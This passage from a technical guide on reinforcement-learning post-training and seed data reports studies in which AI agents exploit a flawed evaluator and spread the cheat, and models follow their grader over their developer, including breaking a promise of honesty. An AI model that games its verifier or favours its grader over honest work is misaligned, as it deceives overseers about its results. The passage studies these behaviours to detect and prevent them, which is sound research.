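On these problems, every accepted attempt is a cheat. Cheats can also far outnumber honest successes on a task the model almost never solves, if the verifier has a flaw the model can exploit, as with the faulty judge described earlier. A trainer who collects the accepted attempts as seeds will teach the policy to cheat.

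In a Google DeepMind experiment that Import AI (2026) describes, a hundred agents worked on 71 open problems, and every successful submission went into a library that all of them could read. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system. The exploit spread through the library and later through direct messages, and some agents that were reluctant at first adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents reported the cheating.

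Agents can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected if the rejected code stays visible. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Systems that search for seeds by showing a model its earlier failures could spread cheats in the same way, so they should remove rejected cheats from the material they reuse. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters.

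Of the agents in Vaid's experiments that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The agents' weights never changed, so the experiments leave open whether an accepted cheat in a training set has lasting effects. SFT on such examples does change the weights, however, and trains the policy directly to reproduce the cheat.

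### Models that side with their grader

A demonstrator may also have learned to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

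To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

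R(grader prefers it, developer doesn't) − R(developer prefers it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model follows the grader. The researchers created the conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. As a check, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

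They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on, although the trend varied between tests. In another test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

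The experiment concerns reinforcement learning and doesn't test whether such a model's examples pass the tendency on. It raises an indirect concern for seeding, because many AI demonstrators learned their skill through extensive reinforcement learning and so may be reward-seekers too. Engels and Nanda also think that once a teacher has acquired a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, later models can acquire it more easily. They present this as useful for passing on good behaviour, but it should apply to bad behaviour too.

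Filtering out examples that mention a grader would catch some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of responses. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

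Reward-seeking doesn't grow in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. The demonstrator's training may therefore matter a great deal. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. This makes a model that has been rewarded for cheating a poor choice of demonstrator, even for tasks where it doesn't cheat.

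### What reinforcement does to an inherited trait

Whether an inherited trait grows or fades depends on how it relates to the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures during reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The seed affects how common each trait is when reinforcement learning begins, but the framework doesn't measure what the seed passes on.

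A simpler calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let x be the share of rollouts that show a trait, a the success rate of those rollouts, and b the success rate of the rest. Among the successful rollouts, the share with the trait is

xa / (xa + (1 − x)b)

If a and b are equal, this share is x, so training on the successes leaves the trait as common as it was, on average. But if the policy learned the skill and the trait from the same seed, rollouts without the trait may rarely succeed. Nearly all the successes then carry the trait, and training spreads it even though the trait doesn't help rollouts succeed.

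A policy can keep using the demonstrator's method even when a better one exists. Suppose that after imitation, 5% of rollouts use the demonstrator's method, which succeeds 20% of the time. Another 0.1% use a cleaner method that succeeds 40% of the time, and the rest fail. Out of 100,000 rollouts, the demonstrator's method produces 1,000 successes and the cleaner one 40. If the trainer keeps only the successes and the policy learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, about 96% of its next rollouts will use the demonstrator's method. The ratio of cleaner rollouts to demonstrator-style ones doubles with each round, so the cleaner method takes six rounds to become more common. If the two methods succeeded equally often, that ratio would stay the same.

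The research group Geodesic calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" and uses a toy model to study how the starting model, including any SFT before reinforcement learning, shapes the outcome. *Physics of RL* presents another toy model, which suggests that a clean start offers only limited protection. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training is varied enough, and a lower starting probability requires more variety. Neither model shows how large these effects are in practice.

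### Safeguards and their limits

A trainer can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by taking seeds from a model with a different base. The Gemini results suggest that changing the teacher can remove traits that filtering leaves behind, and PrefixRL showed that a Llama policy could learn from the openings of a Qwen model's solutions. But a model can still copy visible errors and habits from a teacher with a different base. The new teacher also has its own traits, and it may share some with the old one, for instance if both trained on text from a third model.

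It helps to record where every example came from, including the exact version of the demonstrator, its full prompt, any answers or hints it was given, and the number of failed attempts before the success. If a problem appears later, the trainer can find and replace all the examples from the same source. The trainer can't tell from the record whether a source is bad, though, and the record may not cover the models that the demonstrator itself learned from.

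People can also check a random sample of the examples, or of their parts if the task divides well. By the same reasoning as for failed attempts, finding no bad example among 300 suggests that fewer than about 1% are bad. This holds only for faults that the reader can recognise. Reading all 10,000 lists would not have revealed the cat preference, because they contained only numbers. If people can check only the easier examples, the sample is no longer random, and cheating may be more common on the harder ones, where honest attempts rarely pass.

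Using an example as guidance instead of a training target avoids teaching the policy to reproduce the example's tokens, which probably removes most of the risk of subliminal transfer. It is less effective against visible bad habits, since Vaid's agents copied cheats just from reading them. If a guided rollout copies a cheat and the verifier accepts it, the reward trains the policy to cheat.

A trainer can look for effects of the seed that nobody can see in the examples by repeating the training with seeds from another demonstrator and comparing how the two policies behave on matters unrelated to the task. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal learning varied considerably between data sets from the same teacher, so the trainer needs several sets from each demonstrator to tell a real difference from chance. The tests should use both the system prompt from training and others.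 A comparison can't reveal a trait that both demonstrators pass on, and for the hardest tasks there may be only one system that ever succeeds, and so no second seed to compare.

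## Checking what the run has taught the model

A run can end with a high reward even though the model still depends on its hints, has learned to satisfy a faulty verifier, or has only become more reliable at giving answers it could already find. A trainer needs a different test to detect each of these problems.

### Five tests on the finished model

The trainer should remove every hint, partial solution and extra tool that the policy won't have in normal use, then measure its success on the plain problems. POPE's guided training passed this test on hard mathematics, but not all guidance leads to gains that remain once it is removed. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on physics problems that it almost never solved, and gave it each problem's physical set-up in one of five ways. The help changed the model during training, but Yang could not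 show that the model solved new problems without help any better than one trained with plain reinforcement learning.

The next check uses held-out problems, which the run never used for training or for choosing when to stop. For programs that simulate a bouncing ball, *RL Grokking Recipe* separates these into harder versions of familiar problems, new combinations of familiar skills, and cases that need a different kind of solution. Trained models did well on the first two and poorly on the last. Testing only on harder versions would therefore exaggerate how widely the skill applies.

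The trainer should then compare pass@1 and pass@k with the starting model's, using the same number of attempts, sampling temperature and token limit. If the run began with SFT on a seed, the comparison should include the model before and after SFT. Otherwise the trainer may credit reinforcement learning with gains that came from SFT.

The token limit strongly affects comparisons between trained models and their starting models. Yang compared 20 published models with their starting models and selected problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%, so much of their apparent weakness came from failing to finish within the shorter limit. The prompt matters too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026)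 made a base model begin every response with "Alright", as its trained version did. This raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

After that, a verifier that wasn't used in training should score the same responses. It might be a new set of program tests, or a proof checker if training used only final answers. In Yang's comparison, the largest model's estimated gain on problems the starting model couldn't solve was 1.3 percentage points with the usual answer-matching program and 0.4 with a different judge.

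Finally, people should read whatever they can follow. Yang had a language model compare 143 pairs of solutions, and it flagged many steps as used only by the trained model. Yang checked a random sample of these and confirmed 10 of the 26 that could be settled. Nine of those 10 steps also appeared in other attempts by the starting model.

### When pass@1 rises and pass@128 falls

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a trainer tests a model on 100 held-out problems of three kinds, before and after training.

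| Invented example | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on 40 medium problems | 30% | 80% |
| Success rate on 30 hard problems | 3% | 0.1% |
| Success rate on 30 very hard problems | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 on all 100 | 12.9% | 32.0% |
| Pass@8 on all 100 | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Pass@128 on all 100 | 69.4% | 43.6% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one answer per problem, because it is right two and a half times as often. The starting model does better from about six attempts onward, so it suits someone who can check many answers and needs only one good one. That is often the case in situation (b), where nobody knows an answer but people can check one.

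The loss also makes further training harder. The chance that a group of 32 rollouts on a hard problem contains a success fell from 62% before the run to about 3% after it, so most groups on these problems now provide no training signal. The trainer should keep the starting model, because it can still supply solutions to these problems.

### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training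 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones, an effect researchers call *sharpening*. By contrast, training models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised their success rate at every number of attempts.

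One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a model judge accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

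A stronger reply comes from tasks where the starting model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* used a puzzle in which the model writes a program, in an unfamiliar language, to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement. Rewarding the model for each test passed helped a little, though it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. The trainers then went back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

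The best evidence for new abilities is in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented set of rules for rewriting strings, so they knew exactly what it had been trained on and could check every step it took. The task was to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the hardest problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid step, a technique absent from its earlier training.

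Fine-tuning the same model on its successful attempts alone improved it faster at first but soon levelled off. This trained the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes the model less likely to take steps that are more common in the failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required. However, the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with more tokens the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The training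 clearly produced a new, shorter procedure, but this doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't have solved before at any length.

Other evidence from 2026 supports sharpening. Yang splits the change in pass@1 into *finishing*, *reliability* and *reach*. Leaving reach aside, the other two terms are

finishing = (f₁ − f₀) · c₁

reliability = f₀ · (c₁ − c₀)

where f is the share of attempts that finish within the token limit, c is the share of finished attempts that are correct, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. Suppose training raises f from 60% to 90% and c from 50% to 55%. Pass@1 then rises from 30% to 49.5%, and 16.5 of those 19.5 points come from finishing.

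Reach is the share of problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the share on which the trained model did the same. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four test sets. The definition is strict because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once.

Zhang and colleagues had a base model write responses, but wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in pass@1 therefore came from a small share of the tokens, though changing even a few can alter the whole course of a solution.

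The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the ten-step task described earlier, practice only made each step more reliable, yet the model went from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on steps the model can already do lets it produce solutions it could not produce before. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models trained on the Countdown number puzzle also learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and to build expressions of new shapes.

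The model may still need to see examples of how to combine the parts of a problem first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model could do each part, but reinforcement learning improved its performance on problems with three to five parts only if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems.

A few worked solutions can make a similar difference in ordinary mathematics. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond their limits, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from more varied guessing, because two of the three test sets were AIME exams, where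 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

Sharpening therefore better describes ordinary runs on problems that a model can sometimes solve. Runs that taught the model something new got their first successes from easier problems, partial credit or a teacher. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading models.

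### Why zero successes is the sharpest test

If a success rate rises from 20% to 60%, sharpening is enough to explain it. Sharpening is a much less plausible explanation if the starting model fails every attempt and the trained one succeeds often, so the most informative problems are those where the starting model had no measured successes.

Repeated failures before training can't prove that the model was unable to solve a problem. A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution. Even after 1,024 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. It is more useful to compare how many attempts the model needs before and after training.

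Choosing problems because the starting model failed on them biases the results, since some of those failures were bad luck. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, and that its trained version got right. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in eight attempts. After more sampling and a closer reading, that difference between the models remained for just 3.5% of the problems. The trainer should therefore choose problems with one batch of attempts and measure success with another.

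Testing many problems of the same kind puts a tighter upper limit on the starting model's success rate, because the attempts can be pooled. It failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest string problems, so its average success rate on them was probably below 0.01%. Attempts can't be pooled this way for a single famous open problem.

### How training can lose good answers

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain one way coverage can fall while the reward rises. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best response. They construct a problem on which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average, yet basic policy-gradient training makes the best response extremely rare before it recovers, which they call *coverage collapse*. The number of training steps needed to get close to the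 best reward grows exponentially as the allowed gap shrinks. The collapse happens even when training uses exact averages instead of samples, so more rollouts wouldn't prevent it.

The cause is that training adjusts common responses faster than rare ones. If each response y has its own parameter θ_y, one step changes it by

Δθ_y = α · π(y) · (r(y) − J)

where α is the step size, π(y) the response's current probability, r(y) its reward, and J the average reward. A decent response that is already common can therefore grow much faster than a better one that is rare. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the better one can shrink. The table shows an invented example with α = 1.

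| Response | Reward | Starting probability | After one ordinary step | After one round of the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 0 | 25% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| Decent | 0.9 | 70% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Best | 1 | 5% | 4.7% | 6.4% |

The ordinary step raises the average reward from 0.68 to 0.73 but makes the best response less likely. This couldn't happen in the exact calculation with a single prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, because the average reward would then be the chance of a correct answer. In real runs with pass-or-fail rewards, coverage probably falls for other reasons, such as different problems sharing the same parameters and small groups of sampled responses missing rare successes.

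A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement is too weak to protect the best response until that response has become very rare. In line with this, Yue and colleagues found that adding a small drift penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

The remedy is to keep the penalty strong but regularly reset the *reference*, the model from which the penalty measures drift, to the latest policy. Each round then aims for

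π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · e^(ηr(y))

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The last column of the table uses η = 1. The best response gets the largest multiplier in every round, so its probability never falls if each round reaches its target exactly. If the rounds come close enough to their targets, Huang and colleagues prove that for most prompts the policy always gives best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. For a simplified kind of model, they also prove that versions of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and GRPO with these resets avoid the exponential delay.

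*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long runs in which progress stalled or scores on a programming test dropped sharply. The developers reset both the reference and the optimizer's internal records, which restored stable training. This is encouraging, but because they did both at once, the reference reset may not account for all of the recovery.

Resetting can preserve only the coverage a model already has. If the starting model almost never gives a good answer, the guarantee helps very little and the trainer still needs a seed. After several resets, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, so unrelated behaviour can drift further, and the trainer should keep comparing the policy with the original.

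### Tests for tasks nobody can check

In situation (c), where nobody can reliably check an answer, pass@k loses most of its meaning. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, a model that is always wrong still gets at least one of 128 attempts accepted 99.9% of the time. A trainer can remove the hints and see whether the model's answers change, but can't tell whether they are still right.

Held-out problems with known answers remain useful if they resemble the real task. A second judge also remains useful, within the limits described earlier. People can still inspect the parts of an answer that they understand, such as a calculation within an economic plan. They can also ask the model to predict near-future events and score the predictions later. For the transit system in OpenAI's example, a forecast of next month's passenger numbers on an existing line would be a fair test.

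This evidence can expose a bad model more easily than it can confirm a good one. A wrong calculation is a good reason to distrust a plan, but a plan with correct calculations can still be bad. If the model passes every available test, the trainer knows that it is competent on the parts and related problems that people can check. Trusting it on the parts they can't check means assuming that this competence carries over.

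### Warning signs during the run

Many problems show up in the records before training ends. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book about failed training runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500 samples. The table lists the most likely cause of each sign and a first check, but most signs have more than one possible cause.

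| Warning sign | Likely cause | First check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward stays at zero | No successes, or a fault in the scoring | Read failed attempts and test the verifier on a known good answer |
| The reward rises but held-out accuracy falls | Reward hacking or memorised training problems | Read accepted attempts and score them with another verifier |
| Success rises only when hints are present | The policy copies or depends on the hints | Test the plain problems throughout the run |
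| Pass@1 rises but pass@k falls | The policy has lost rare solutions | Compare each problem's success rate with the starting model's |
| The gain disappears with a higher token limit | The policy has mainly learned to finish sooner | Count unfinished attempts by both models |
| The average reward levels off near the share of easy problems | The policy is learning only the easy problems | Record the reward for each level of difficulty |
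| Responses become nearly identical | Training has removed too much variety | Count distinct approaches among correct attempts |
| Drift from the reference jumps while progress stalls | Training has become unstable | Return to an earlier checkpoint and try a reset |
| A long flat stretch ends in a sudden jump | The policy has found a real method or a flaw in the verifier | Read the first successful attempts |
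| Results change when someone repeats the test | Too few problems or attempts, or different sampling settings | Repeat with a larger test and identical settings |

A flat success rate is not always a reason to stop training. In the robot puzzle, a trainer who stopped after 400 steps of pass-or-fail training would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The success rate at that point was low but no longer zero, so the policy still had occasional successes to learn from. If thousands of attempts produce no successes, continuing is unlikely to help.
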